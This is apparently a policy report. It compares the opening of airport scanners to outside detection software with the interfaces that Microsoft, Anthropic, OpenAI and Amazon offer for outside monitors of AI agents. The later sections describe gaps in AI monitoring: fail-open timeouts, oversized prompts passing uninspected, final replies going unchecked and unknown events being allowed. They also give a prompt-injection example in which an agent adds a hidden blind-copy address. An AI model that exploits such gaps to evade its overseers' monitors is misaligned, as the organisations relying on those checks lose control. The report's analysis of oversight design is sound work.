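One of the 18 requirements is to protect the algorithms. A competitor could copy a stolen algorithm. Worse, a terrorist could use it to privately test different ways of packing a bomb until it failed to detect one. The algorithm can stay secret even if the interface is open, because other companies need to know only its inputs and outputs.

The scanner makers also had objections. Their European trade association, EOS, accepts in slides published by ALERT that open architecture could bring outside algorithms and easier integration, but it lists unsolved problems with certification, intellectual property, reliability and liability. AI developers could raise similar objections. EOS wrote its own interface and worked through specific uses for it. It also joined ACI Europe and TSA in writing a second version of the airports' document, which addresses many of the problems listed in the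 slides. The makers' involvement suggests that they objected partly to the terms of access and would accept access in some form.

### What the prototypes could do

Sandia worked first on connecting algorithms to scanners and left accuracy for later. Cox's 2016 plan was to install the library on one X-ray machine, connect one algorithm, add a second, and finally use a simulated passenger risk score to choose between them. Even at that last stage, the algorithms only had to produce a "basic non-accurate threat signal". The team demonstrated the library with a CT scanner from Analogic in August 2017 and later took it to Boston to run on a scanner from another maker, IDSS. The code for the first full version was complete by March 2018.

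The most important result came from Stratovan, which had previously made medical software. TSA reported in March 2018 that the company's algorithm had run on CT machines from two makers, Rapiscan and Smiths (formerly Morpho), with detection performance that it called "comparable", presumably to that of the makers' own software. The result is evidence against the argument, which scanner makers and AI developers could both make, that outsiders don't know their systems well enough to write good detection software for them.

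The evidence is limited, however. The briefing gives no detection or false-alarm rates. The comparison covered only two threat sizes, which TSA labels 75% and 50% "threat mass", and used only single-energy data, which provides less information about what an object is made of than data from two X-ray energies. Certification was still a goal for later in the year.

*TSA eyes open-systems explosives detection software for rapid upgrades to airport security* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, October 2018) reported that TSA planned to give Stratovan another contract, worth about $3 million. The work included extending the algorithm to detect home-made explosives and integrating it into a detection machine. This suggests that the earlier version could process both makers' scans but wasn't yet part of a working scanner. TSA planned to award the contract without competition, so it relied on Stratovan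 alone for software that was meant to end its dependence on single suppliers.

Stratovan's result also applies better to some AI monitors than to others. Two CT scanners measure the same physical property, how strongly each part of the bag absorbs X-rays, so one algorithm can learn to read scans from both once the format is the same. A monitor that reads text can likewise work across models. A shared file format wouldn't let one activation probe do so, because the 300th number in one model's activation vector has no fixed relation to the 300th in another's.

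The project's other test used algorithms from a public contest. The Department of Homeland Security published body scans on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, and asked for algorithms that could find hidden objects. Hundreds of people took part, and the department chose eight winners. Sandia National Laboratories wrapped the winning algorithms in the library's interface and packaged them to run on different operating systems. In May 2019 the team connected them to a prototype body scanner. Sandia called their performance "excellent" but gave no figures. The test showed that people with no scanner and no connection to a scanner maker could write algorithms that ran on a scanner, as long as somebody supplied the data and handled the integration.

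Selling such an algorithm to the government was much harder. When Stratovan started, it had no security clearance and had never worked with a government agency, and payment delays were hard on such a small company. Wiley wrote that working with TSA took "Act(s) of Congress" and that he wasn't kidding. He credited research grants with keeping the company in the field long enough to win its first TSA contracts in 2013. Even with a perfect interface, an AI developer could end up with few outside monitors if small firms can't afford the approval process.

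TSA had presented the platform from the start as a prototype that didn't change how it bought equipment. In 2022 the team hoped to begin tests at selected airports later that year, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Computer code may help speed up airport security*. In February 2024 TSA was still showing the system in a laboratory, and airport demonstrations were yet to come. ICAO's *Advancing the U.S. Transportation Security Administration (TSA) Open Architecture*, a US government paper from May 2026, says that the agency still mostly buys self-contained machines with the maker's own hardware and software.

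## What opening airport scanners achieved

By late 2026, one outside company's detection software was running at some American checkpoints and had passed Europe's common tests. The planners had expected much greater progress much earlier. In January 2022, Sandia's team still hoped to have the platform in selected airports by the end of the year, and one member told Sandia Lab News that it would "change the safety profile of airports rapidly".

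TSA planned to use its power as a buyer to open up airport scanners. In *Transportation Security Administration publishes Open Architecture Roadmap* (2023), the agency's head said all future airport screening contracts would require interoperable equipment or software. Yet almost three years later, TSA was still buying mostly self-contained machines.

### Outside software at American checkpoints

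SeeTrue makes software that searches scans of carry-on bags for prohibited items. SeeTrue (2026) announced in July that TSA had certified the software for use with the ConneCT, a CT scanner made by Analogic. The company had first installed the software at Indianapolis airport during the Indianapolis 500 motor race, in lanes for PreCheck travellers, whom TSA vets in advance. It then extended the software to PreCheck lanes at airports in several football World Cup host cities before the tournament began on 11 June.

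This is the clearest case of outside detection software in use at American checkpoints, but the evidence comes from SeeTrue, which sells the software. The company doesn't give the number of lanes or the detection and false-alarm rates, or say whether the software stayed in use after the tournament. It also describes connecting its product directly to existing scanners and doesn't mention Sandia's library. The installations therefore show that a software firm and a scanner maker can work together, but not that any qualified firm can now connect through a public interface, which was the aim of Sandia's project.

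Another outsider, Pangiam, tried before SeeTrue. ITPro's *TSA greenlights trials for Pangiam's AI-based baggage screening solution in Arlington* reported an agreement to test Pangiam's software, which was built on open architecture standards.

A shortage of CT scanners also limits what outside software can do in the United States, because an algorithm written for CT images doesn't help in a lane that still has an older machine. Sununu (2026), the head of the main US airline association, told a House committee in *TSA Modernization* that at current funding TSA won't have CT scanners at every checkpoint until fiscal year 2049. TSA says it could finish by 2029 with enough money.

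The other is that officers generally still look at every image, so a better algorithm saves less time than it could. TSA has been piloting "image on alarm only", in which the officer sees an image only if the software flags the bag. Chris McLaughlin, chief executive of Dallas Fort Worth airport, told the same hearing that the CT pilots were promising, and he urged TSA to try the procedure on older X-ray machines in low-risk settings. The procedure would give the algorithm much more power over screening, because no officer would look at a bag that it had passed. With most AI monitors, people already see a session only after software has flagged it.

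### Two entries on the European list

Europe keeps better public records. The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an intergovernmental body, coordinates laboratory tests of security equipment and publishes the configurations that pass. One of its lists covers automated detectors of prohibited items. The July 2026 edition (ECAC, 2026) includes only two developers: SeeTrue, an outside company, and Smiths Detection, a scanner maker that wrote software for its own machines.

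| Part of the entry | SeeTrue | Smiths Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | Analogic ConneCT and Rapiscan 920CT | Smiths HI-SCAN 6040 CTiX and CTiX Model S |
| Algorithm version | 41.11.0 | 20-72-11 and 20-78-41 |
| Trays | Three, with part numbers | Six, with part numbers |
| Operating procedure | A test document from January 2023 | A numbered Smiths document |
| First date | 7 January 2026 | 10 April 2026 |
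| Later dates | 6 February | 20 May and 28 July |

ECAC's entries are specific enough to name the trays, presumably because a tray appears in every scan and could hide or distort what lies in it. The results are valid only for the listed configuration, so an airport that installed SeeTrue's next version, or bought trays from a fourth supplier, could not rely on this entry as it stands.

According to a footnote to SeeTrue's entry, the scanner's manufacturer supported and consented to the evaluation. SeeTrue's software passed the test on its merits, but SeeTrue relied on another company's cooperation to have it tested. A published image format doesn't remove that dependence, because someone still has to provide a scanner, connect the software to it and answer the laboratory's questions about the machine.

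SeeTrue also had an easier way into the market than a firm that wants to replace a scanner maker's software, because its product does an additional job. ECAC keeps a separate list of scanners that detect explosives in cabin bags, and the ConneCT appears there with an explosives algorithm under Analogic's name. Stratovan, which wrote an explosives algorithm for TSA, was competing with something that every scanner maker already sold.

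### Updates and approvals

ECAC has a shorter route for minor changes. If its management group agrees that a change doesn't affect detection, the entry stays on the list with a new date and the mark "CC", for configuration change. Smiths' entry received that mark on 20 May. The mark "CE" is for corrections of typing errors and similar slips, which is why SeeTrue's entry has a February date.

The much longer list of explosives scanners, also from ECAC (2026), gives an idea of what happens over several years. The ConneCT appears with algorithm 9.04 in September 2017, with algorithm 9.07 in March 2018, and with the same algorithm but another maker's tray in December 2018. The first two entries gained a CC mark in July 2026, apparently because the tray's supplier had changed its name. The six months between algorithm versions is close to the update every few months that Sandia hoped for, but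 the scanner's maker was updating its own algorithm and didn't need anyone else's consent.

TSA also ties its findings to a specific configuration. In one letter, a TSA engineer, Quinones, certified a second model of a Smiths scanner "as-tested", with one named software version. Smiths did not have to restart the certification process, because TSA relied on a "differential regression test" showing that the new model met the same detection requirements as the one already certified.

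ECAC states that each country's aviation security authority must decide whether airports can use a product, and that ECAC's own evaluation is neither an approval nor a certification. Within the European Union, equipment that passes ECAC's tests automatically becomes eligible for EU approval. A national authority can also approve a product before ECAC lists it. Passenger Terminal Today (2025) reported in April 2025 that the Dutch authority had approved SeeTrue's software on the ConneCT after tests at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. The ECAC listing followed nine months later.

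SeeTrue's chief executive said at the time that the industry had been discussing this type of software for almost ten years, and that his was the only independent software company to have passed the test. Approval has taken far longer than installation, which the company says can be completed within hours.

An ECAC listing shows that a configuration met a standard in a laboratory, not that an airport has bought the product, and there is little public evidence of routine use in Europe. The EU Global Threats programme's *AI-powered Weapons Detection in X-ray and CT Scanning Systems* (2026) describes an assessment which found that sellers make large claims about automated weapons detection and that outsiders have had difficulty verifying them. In slides published by ALERT, one scanner maker points to gaps between what authorities certify and what happens in real use, mainly in the number of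 false alarms.

### Independent testing that vendors did not choose

TSA also tried to open up equipment testing, separately from the effort to open scanners to outside algorithms. Anyone who wants to sell an algorithm to TSA has to pass the agency's tests, and these were a bottleneck. TSA reported in 2020 that about 51% of systems failed, and a TSA official estimated that even a system with no failures took about 24 months to qualify.

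In 2013 TSA began to encourage vendors to hire independent laboratories, either before they applied or after a failure. *TSA Acquisitions* (2020), a report by Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that outside testers had been used only five times by September 2020. In three of those cases, TSA had sent a vendor to an outside tester after repeated failures. One of the three systems qualified after almost four years of operational testing, another qualified after more than seven, and the third vendor gave up. The other two cases were checks on newly installed screening lanes at San Francisco and LaGuardia airports.

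Vendors had good reasons not to use outside testers. TSA's tests were free to them, while outside testers quoted prices from tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Vendors who paid for outside testing still had to go through TSA's own tests. When the three failed systems came back from outside testers, TSA retested them in full instead of accepting the outside results. TSA also usually allowed about 90 days between publishing its requirements and closing applications, which vendors said was too little time even to adapt a machine, let alone have someone test it.

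TSA's caution is understandable because a vendor chooses and pays its own tester, which gives the tester an interest in keeping the vendor happy. Retesting protects the agency against that. At San Francisco, TSA did accept outside results in place of its own. The agency knew the tester, had approved the test plan in advance and watched the work, and the contract barred the equipment's manufacturer from doing the testing. The machines had also already qualified, so a mistake would have mattered less.

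In Defense Daily's *Security Industry Concerned About TSA's Plans For Third Party Testing, Open Architecture*, industry official T.J. Shultz warned early on that third-party testing might add costs and delays without solving the problem. The later record supports him. According to GAO, TSA has identified no vendor that chose third-party testing after October 2020. Vendors told the agency that it cost substantially more than their other options. In May 2025 a senior TSA official ordered staff to stop tracking voluntary use of third-party testing because officials expected none in the foreseeable future.

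TSA hasn't abandoned the idea altogether. In May 2026 it posted version 2.1 of its framework for third-party testing (TSA 2026). According to the notice, outside data "can be accepted to help inform the assessment" of a system, with TSA's oversight. This allows TSA to use the data but doesn't commit it to skipping any of its own tests, so a vendor still can't know in advance whether paying an outside laboratory will save time.

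TSA had told Congress that outside testing would bring in more suppliers. GAO found no evidence for this, and officials and companies doubted it because small firms could least afford the fees. For a separate report on TSA's suppliers, small businesses told GAO that they struggled with the testing process and had trouble finding out what the security requirements were. Makers of AI monitors could face the same problem if each had to pay for an independent evaluation and every AI developer then repeated it.

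### The algorithm contest and the shortage of scans

The 2017 contest for body-scan algorithms was TSA's most direct attempt to find new talent, and Sandia later connected the winning entries to a prototype scanner. A Department of Homeland Security official told HSToday that the department wanted to reach "beyond the screening equipment industry". The contest drew 518 teams, according to *tsa kaggle*, the code published by Daks, a contestant who ranked 33rd. That entry needed about a terabyte of storage and a gaming graphics card, so equipment costs kept few people out.

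The department paid $1.5 million to eight winners. According to MeriTalk's *DHS names screening algorithm contest winners*, the first prize of $500,000 went to Jeremy Walthers, who used a set of deep learning models to process images taken from several angles. The second-place entry combined two- and three-dimensional data.

There is no public sign that TSA put any of the eight algorithms into airports. The agency later deployed a new algorithm on its body scanners, and Defense Daily's *New Algorithm To Lower False Alarms In Body Scanners Is Effective* reports that a TSA official told Congress it had cut the false-alarm rate by half. The article doesn't connect this algorithm with the contest, so its account is evidence that better software can improve machines already in airports, but not that the software came from outsiders. To turn a winning entry into a product, someone has to connect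 it to a scanner, get it certified and maintain it for years, and the prize money didn't pay anyone to do this.

The government supplied contestants with scans, but the contest rules barred them from sharing the scans publicly, so the data didn't become generally available to later developers. Even Sandia had to go to some trouble to collect scans of real threats. One of its optical engineers told Sandia Lab News that airport scanners are "locked down", so his team bought an X-ray machine, set up its own checkpoint at an explosives range on an air force base and scanned suitcases containing real explosives. The team could then collect in hours what would otherwise have taken a full day.

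Data remained the main constraint in 2026. The assessment for the EU Global Threats programme calls automated weapons detectors "data constrained", especially for items that rarely turn up in luggage, such as gun parts. The threat is also changing. Police and customs officers report seizing relatively more parts and fewer whole guns, and smugglers can divide the parts among several bags. Guns made from carbon-infused polymers, some 3D-printed, have different densities and look different in X-ray images. The assessment recommends that the EU build a large shared library of scans for training and testing. This would help outsiders most, since they have no scanners of their own to collect images.

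### Why scanner makers held back

Scanner makers had commercial reasons to keep their interfaces private. A maker that opens its interface gives up some control over upgrades, from which a seller with locked-in customers can expect to earn money later. In July 2022, Defense Daily's *TSA, International Partners Press Ahead on Open Architecture for Security Technology* reported that makers were reluctant to stop selling systems with proprietary interfaces. The airports, TSA and the makers' trade association were still discussing how to protect intellectual property.

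The makers' public arguments were about quality. An article on Smiths and other manufacturers in Airport Business (2022) accepts that open architecture would let airports update mixed fleets of machines and share data more easily. But it says that common standards must not compromise screening data or how well the system works, and that the companies were exploring how "open" such systems should be. These concerns may be both sincere and in the makers' interests. When a scanner misses a weapon, the public will probably blame its maker.

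Some makers wanted to build outside ideas into their own products. In industry slides that ALERT published, one company says it is always interested in licensing technology from laboratories, universities and other firms to add to its own range. Licensing can improve detection, and it gives a small developer a quick way to reach airports. But the maker still controls which algorithms a customer can have, and nobody outside the company checks its judgement.

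SeeTrue's experience suggests that a scanner maker's resistance depends on the deal. Analogic's chief executive welcomed the Dutch approval because it gave his customers more capabilities. This fits Farrell and Weiser's argument that a platform's owner will open it when other firms' products make it more valuable. Smiths is a harder test because it sells competing software. SeeTrue said in April 2025 that its product could already run on Smiths' machines. Smiths' own software reached the European list a year later, and Smiths Detection (2026) announced a TSA certification in August 2026. On 8 December 2026 SeeTrue announced certification on the Smiths HI-SCAN 6040 CTiX, one of the two models in Smiths' own European entry. Smiths' competing product therefore didn't keep SeeTrue off the machine permanently, though Smiths' software was certified first.

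### How far the comparison with AI holds

No customer of an AI company has the buying power that TSA has in the market for airport scanners. The agency handles screening at more than 400 airports and had about 15,000 machines in use or on the way in 2020, so it can require an interface in its contracts and expect makers to take notice. If TSA still gets mostly closed machines three years after announcing that it would stop accepting them, ordinary customers are unlikely to persuade an AI developer to expose its models' activations.

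But TSA's size also slowed deployment. One company in the ALERT slides complains that new technology is hard to deploy in the United States because every airport must have the same equipment, and asks for individual airports to have more say. A business that uses an AI model can try an outside text monitor on its own traffic without waiting for a national programme. Adoption of monitors that read prompts, replies and tool calls should therefore be faster than the American scanner record suggests. Customers can't try monitors that read activations in the same way, because only the developer can provide the activations.

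The American market may soon offer a better comparison. Under the Gold+ programme, airports can hire private companies for screening. According to *What to know about TSA Gold+* (Ramirez Uribe, 2026), Tampa, Charleston and Des Moines were the first to join, and changes could come in 2027. The screeners' union, which opposes the plan, told Congress that contractors would manage the technology as well as the staff. If contractors can choose their own software, outside developers will have several possible buyers instead of one. But a contractor could just as easily sign with a single scanner maker and leave things as they are.

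Scanners also have the advantage that an X-ray image means much the same on every maker's machine, which is why Stratovan's algorithm could work on two makers' machines. Even so, SeeTrue needed separate certifications for Analogic's and Smiths' scanners, and the European entry even specifies the trays' part numbers. A text monitor may likewise need a separate test for each AI model, because models phrase things differently and make different mistakes. A probe's maker would have to retrain it for each model before testing could start.

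Airport scanning and frontier AI differ most in their pace of change. Airports keep scanners for years, so a 24-month qualification process is slow but tolerable. AI companies replace their leading models within months, so a monitor that took 24 months to approve would be certified for a model that hardly anyone still used.

TSA's differential test is a more useful precedent for AI monitors than ECAC's treatment of minor changes, under which an approved monitor could stay approved as long as an update didn't affect detection. Engineers can often tell in advance that a change to a scanner is harmless, such as a new name for the tray supplier, but they usually can't do this for a change to an AI model, and a probe generally needs retraining for each new version anyway. For a differential test, an evaluator could keep a fixed set of harmful and harmless requests, run the old and new versions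 of the model on it with the monitor attached, and compare the detection and false-alarm rates. Unlike testing a scanner with explosives, this needs no special site and could take only hours, provided that the developer gives the evaluator access to the new model before release.

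## Interfaces that AI companies already offer to outside monitors

Microsoft and Anthropic let business customers connect outside monitors that can stop an AI agent mid-task. Amazon sells a monitor that works with other companies' models, and OpenAI and Anthropic export conversation records to security companies. Outsiders gained this access much faster than they gained access to airport scanners, but it covers only text and activity records, not model activations.

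### One tool call in Copilot Studio

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's product for building agents that work with a company's own email, databases and other tools. Its built-in defences look for prompt injection, meaning text that tricks an agent into leaking data or misusing a tool. In September 2025 Microsoft added a hook, first as a public preview, that lets customers add a monitor of their choice, which it called "bring your own protection". A Microsoft notice reposted by the IT company Itelio gave 10 December 2025 as the date of general release.

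Microsoft's guide for monitor developers includes an example. A user asks an agent to email a customer and, when the agent asks which one, names John Doe. The agent looks up the address with one tool and plans to send the email with another. Before the agent uses the second tool, Copilot Studio sends the monitor this information:

| Field | Content in the example | Always sent? |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | "Send an email to the customer" | Yes |
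| Agent's explanation for choosing the tool | "User wants to notify customer" | No |
| Recent conversation | Three messages, the last naming John Doe | No |
| Outputs of earlier tools | customer@foobar.com | No |
| Tool definition | "Send email", with the inputs it accepts | Yes |
| Input values | To: customer@foobar.com; blind copy: hacker@evil.com | Yes |
| Metadata | Identifiers for the agent, conversation and user | Mostly |

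The agent has added a blind copy to an address that nobody mentioned. The monitor's reply has one required field, blockAction, which is true or false, and can include a numeric code and a written reason. The monitor returns "true" and gives the noncompliant address as the reason, so the agent stops and tells the user that the system has blocked the message. If the monitor had returned "false", the email would have gone out and the user would have noticed nothing.

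The monitor has one second to reply. If it doesn't, the agent uses the tool anyway by default, although Microsoft's guide for administrators says they can choose to block the call instead. The default matters most in long tasks. Suppose a monitor answers in time on 99% of calls and its delays are independent. A task with 50 tool calls then has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of including at least one that the monitor didn't check. With the stricter setting, the same monitor would interrupt about 40% of such tasks just because a reply was late.

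The time limit also restricts what kind of monitor a customer can use. A small classifier or a check against a list of forbidden addresses can return a result within a second, but an automated investigator like OpenAI's probably can't.

The monitor doesn't receive the result of the tool call it is judging. If the agent later uses another tool, Copilot Studio can include the earlier result in its next message to the monitor. But if the agent replies to the user without using another tool, the monitor receives neither the result nor the reply. An agent could therefore look up a confidential salary, which might be a permitted use of the tool, and then reveal it to the wrong employee without the monitor receiving the figure. The listed fields also don't include the agent's standing instructions. Copilot Studio doesn't call the monitor for "classic" agents, which follow scripted steps instead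 of choosing their own tools.

### The companies that connect to it

Customers can use Microsoft's own Defender, build a monitor themselves or buy one. Zenity, which specialises in securing AI agents, offers one. So does the security company Palo Alto Networks, according to its *Prisma AIRS Integrates with Microsoft Copilot Studio for AI Security*. Miller (2025) points out in the analyst's report *Defender for Cloud Apps Helps Protect Copilot Studio Agents* that any other company can connect too, because Microsoft has published the interface.

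A monitor may not use everything it receives. CrowdStrike, another large security company, offers a monitor called AIDR. Pangea's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collectors*, the documentation for connecting it, says that AIDR analyses only the tool's name and input values. AIDR could therefore block the blind copy if the customer's rules forbade outside addresses, but it couldn't tell whether the main address belonged to John Doe without analysing the conversation and the earlier lookup.

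AIDR still receives and logs the conversation. Microsoft doesn't let customers choose which fields to share, so suppliers receive private messages that their monitors don't analyse. Microsoft also warns that a supplier may store the data in another region under different policies.

AIDR has rules that remove sensitive data, such as a card number, and let the rest of a message through. Copilot Studio accepts only a decision to allow or block the whole tool call, so there these rules report the problem and allow the call unchanged. A customer that has used such rules elsewhere might assume that they also remove the data in Copilot Studio.

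The hook lets customers switch to another monitor if a supplier changes its terms. Microsoft announced that from 1 July 2026 its own security monitoring of agents would require a licence for a newer product, Agent 365. Existing Agent 365 customers' blocking rules would also stop working that day until the customers set them up again. A Copilot Studio customer that disliked these terms could connect another company's monitor without rebuilding its agents.

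### Anthropic's check before the model runs

Anthropic introduced a similar interface in August 2026 for Claude Enterprise, its plan for large organisations. The launch announcement, *Inference hooks* (2026), describes an "open, webhook-based protocol", meaning that Anthropic's servers call the monitor over the web in a published format. It names Netskope, Palo Alto Networks, Proofpoint and Zscaler as security companies whose servers customers can use.

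Anthropic's interface differs from Copilot Studio's mainly in letting the monitor act before the model has read anything. When a user submits a prompt, Anthropic sends the conversation to the monitor and waits for it to return "allow" or "deny". A denied prompt never reaches the model. The monitor also checks tool results before the model reads them, and may catch instructions planted in a web page. Customers can also turn on a check of tool calls before they run, according to Anthropic's current documentation, *Inference hooks*.

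With that setting on, a monitor could have stopped the agent in the backup example from logging in with the administrator's password, but only if it recognised the problem from the command. Anthropic's *Develop an Inference hooks integration* states that the protocol never includes Claude's hidden reasoning, the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) or raw files. The monitor receives only text extracted from attachments, so a screenshot of a confidential document passes through uninspected. Claude's final reply also reaches the user unchecked, and the monitor sees it only if the user continues the conversation.

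If Claude proposes several tool calls at once, the monitor gives one verdict for all of them, so it can't allow a harmless file search and block a deletion proposed with it. Anthropic also sends the whole conversation every time, so a monitor that reads all of it will deny every later message until the user edits or removes the one that caused the first denial.

The monitor has five seconds to answer by default, and the customer can extend this to ten. The customer decides whether requests go ahead when the monitor fails. After repeated failures, Anthropic stops contacting the monitor and applies the customer's choice to every request. It waits ten minutes before checking whether the monitor has recovered, unless an administrator intervenes sooner. A customer that chose to let requests through would have no monitoring during that time, and its activity log would show a single entry for the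 whole outage.

Even a working monitor can fail on long conversations. These can reach about 10 megabytes, but the widely used web server nginx rejects requests over 1 megabyte by default. Anthropic counts a rejection as a failure and warns that an oversized prompt could then reach the model uninspected. Monitors must also return "allow" for any type of event they don't recognise. This stops old monitors from interrupting the service when Anthropic extends the protocol, but each monitor leaves the new events unchecked until its maker updates it.

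The checks run on Anthropic's servers, so one setting covers chat, coding and office products, and employees can't avoid the checks by using another device. The setting doesn't cover software that businesses build on Claude, whether through Anthropic's developer platform, Amazon or Google.

Coding agents also have hooks that run on the user's own computer. CrowdStrike's *Claude Code Collector* describes a monitor that uses these hooks in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to allow, block or alter messages. TrueFoundry, which sells software for managing AI models, notes that each developer has to opt in to its own version, whereas the server-side check covers the whole organisation. OpenAI lets customers run their own scripts before and after its coding agent, Codex, uses a tool. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check that the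 company itself provides before its personal agents act.

### Monitors that customers call themselves

A business that builds its own software around a model can add a monitor without a hook from the model's developer. Its software already handles every prompt and reply, so it can send each one to the monitor before passing it on. Suppliers call these monitors guardrails.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells one of the best known of these interfaces. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026) explains that customers can check any text against their own rules without running a model. Each request includes the guardrail, its version, the text, and a label for the text's source, according to AWS's *ApplyGuardrail*. The interface also works with competitors' models, and AWS gives OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini as examples.

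In June 2026 Amazon added a version of Bedrock Guardrails for agents. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) describes a call that a customer can make at any step of an agent's work, choosing different checks each time. A program might check for prompt injection after the agent reads a web page, and for personal data before the agent sends an email. The service returns severity and confidence scores but blocks nothing. The customer's program decides whether to stop, try again or continue.

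These scores let the customer set its own threshold. If a filter returns only yes or no, the customer can measure its performance at only one setting. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem with some commercial services, which didn't return the probability scores that a standard measure of accuracy requires. The paper reports on a workshop that Mozilla and Columbia University held with more than 45 AI specialists.

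Customers can also download a safety classifier and run it themselves. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, reads a conversation and labels it safe or unsafe. The conversation never has to leave the customer's computers, and the classifier doesn't change unless the customer changes it. But the customer has to supply the hardware and write the code that acts on the label.

François and colleagues found that safety tools often duplicated one another and didn't work together, which made them harder to adopt. Mozilla has tried to make adoption easier with a library that gives programmers one way to call many guardrails. The documentation page *Bedrock Guardrails* shows how the library connects to Amazon's service. The library makes it easier to switch guardrails, although each one still has its own rules and categories of harm.

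A gateway is software that sits between a customer's programs and the models they use, so the customer doesn't have to build checks into every program. For instance, agentgateway can send each request and response to Amazon's guardrail service and return an error if either breaks the rules. One set of rules can then cover models from several companies.

A gateway can check only the traffic that passes through it, so it would miss an employee's use of Claude's own app. TrueFoundry's gateway therefore also acts as the monitor for Anthropic's hooks, so the same guardrails cover both the app and the gateway. A gateway could also combine two monitors. Microsoft's and Anthropic's settings each take a single web address, so a customer that wants either of two monitors to be able to block a request needs software at that address to query both. On Copilot Studio, the software would have to query both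 within a second.

### Logs for reviewing monitors

OpenAI and Anthropic also let business customers export records of what their employees do with AI. Anthropic's *Compliance API* provides chats, files and transcripts of agents' work from Claude Enterprise. According to OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*, ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers can get similar records, but only a workspace owner can give an outside tool access to conversations.

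Monitors may receive these records late. Cyberhaven's *ChatGPT Enterprise Deployment Documentation* warns that an event can take up to 30 minutes to appear in OpenAI's logs. When OpenAI monitors its own most capable models, it aims to raise an alert within that time. Anthropic makes records of logins, chats and other activity available within a minute and keeps them for six years, according to its *Query the Activity Feed*. OpenAI keeps its compliance logs for 30 days, so customers who want to look for patterns over several months must store their own copies.

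These exports leave out much of the traffic from software that businesses build on the models. Anthropic's developer platform exports events such as the creation of access keys, but not prompts or replies. OpenAI's compliance logs don't cover applications built on OpenAI's developer platform, according to Enkrypt AI, which makes a monitor for ChatGPT Enterprise. Businesses that build these applications can keep their own logs or use a guardrail.

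Monitors can also lose access to conversations when the company that controls the log format changes it. OpenAI introduced a new system for conversation logs in March 2026 and removed the old one in June. Any monitor that hadn't switched by then would have stopped receiving conversations. OpenAI's documentation names only one outside company, Relativity, as supporting the new conversation logs, although all of OpenAI's listed partners can read other kinds of records.

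A shared format could reduce this kind of work. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for reporting what software is doing, and engineers already use it to track faults and delays. Its conventions for AI give common names to details such as the model used and the number of tokens processed. Anthropic's coding and office agents can send OpenTelemetry records to a customer's system while they work. These records cover events, costs and the computer involved. They can also include prompts and replies, although Anthropic recommends its Compliance API for reading conversations. OpenTelemetry gives a monitor no way to send a decision back, unlike DICOS, the format for airport scans.

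### Catalogues with little evidence of quality

Monitor makers have responded quickly to these interfaces. Help Net Security's *Anthropic adds 28 security and compliance integrations for Claude* (2026) reported on the first large group in May. The current catalogue, Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations*, lists more than 50 companies. By comparison, Europe's list of automated detectors for airport scanners includes only one outside developer.

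The airport list is much shorter, partly because a product must pass a test to be listed. Anthropic's catalogue gives only a short description of each product and usually a link to setup instructions. A customer can learn that a product detects "risky behavior", but not how often it does so or how many false alarms it raises.

One of the few figures comes from Cyera, a data security company, which advertises "95%-precision data classification". Precision is the share of flagged items that belong in the category, not the detection rate. A classifier that flagged 20 files, 19 correctly, would have 95% precision even if it had missed a thousand others. The entry also doesn't identify the data Cyera used to measure precision.

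Customers can gather some evidence of a monitor's performance themselves. Anthropic offers a "shadow mode" in which the monitor gives verdicts on real traffic but blocks nothing, so a customer can count false alarms before anyone loses work. Microsoft keeps audit logs of every exchange with an outside monitor and suggests using them to judge the monitor's performance. Both methods are better at revealing false alarms than misses, because finding misses requires someone to check the requests the monitor judged safe. Few customers see enough serious attacks to measure a detection rate this way.

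### How the interfaces compare

| Interface | What the monitor sees | Power to block | Time limit | Who chooses the monitor | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio | Planned tool call, recent chat, earlier tool outputs | A tool call | 1 second | Customer's administrator | Requires Microsoft's format |
| Anthropic's inference hooks | Conversation, tool calls and results, text from files | A prompt, a tool result or a group of tool calls | 5 seconds by default, 10 at most | Customer's account owner | Requires Anthropic's format |
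| Guardrail service or downloaded classifier | Any text the customer sends | Through the customer's own software | Customer decides | Customer's developers | Works with any model that produces text |
| Gateway | Requests and replies that pass through it | A request or reply | Depends on the setup | Customer | Works across many models |
| Log export | Stored conversations and activity | None | None | Customer's account owner | Separate connection for each AI company |
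| OpenTelemetry records | Events and costs, sometimes conversations | None | None | Customer | Shared format |

The two interfaces that let an outside monitor directly stop a hosted agent use different formats. A monitor has to return "blockAction: true" to Microsoft and "action: deny" to Anthropic, and each company has its own way of proving that a message is genuine. Monitor suppliers can write a separate connection for each. Palo Alto Networks has connected Prisma AIRS to both Claude and Copilot Studio.

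Differences in the data are harder to overcome. Microsoft can send the agent's explanation for choosing a tool, while Anthropic withholds Claude's hidden reasoning. A monitor that compares an agent's stated purpose with its action would lose part of its evidence if a customer moved it from Copilot Studio to Claude. A common standard would therefore need to specify both what information developers provide and how they format it.

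### No outside access to activations

No leading developer appears to offer a public interface through which outside monitors can read the activations of its hosted models. The data that Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon describe in their documentation are text, scores and activity records. François and colleagues also describe models whose internal layers only the builder can access. Companies that run open-weight models themselves can read activations with software such as Undercurrent, and some outside evaluators have worked inside laboratories. Neither arrangement gives a customer's monitor a continuous connection to a closed frontier model.

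The amount of data would also be a problem for existing interfaces. The smallest GPT-2 produces 9,216 activation values for each token, which take up about 18 kilobytes at two bytes per value. Anthropic's protocol allows messages of up to 64 mebibytes, enough for the activations of roughly 3,600 tokens, or several pages of text. Frontier models are far larger, so a message would hold the activations of far fewer tokens. Sending only one layer's activations, which is all a simple probe needs, would reduce the load considerably, but running an outsider's probe in the developer's data centre and sending out only its scores would probably be more practical.

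### Whom these monitors protect

Customers choose and pay for nearly all of these monitors, so the monitors serve customers' interests first. Anthropic says the most common use of its inference hooks is to prevent data loss, such as when an employee pastes confidential records into a prompt. Many of the products in its catalogue do similar work or keep records for lawyers and auditors.

This often helps with safety too. A company doesn't want its agent to use an administrator's password without permission or email a stranger, whether an attacker caused it or the model misbehaved on its own. The supplier also earns its income from the customer rather than the AI developer.

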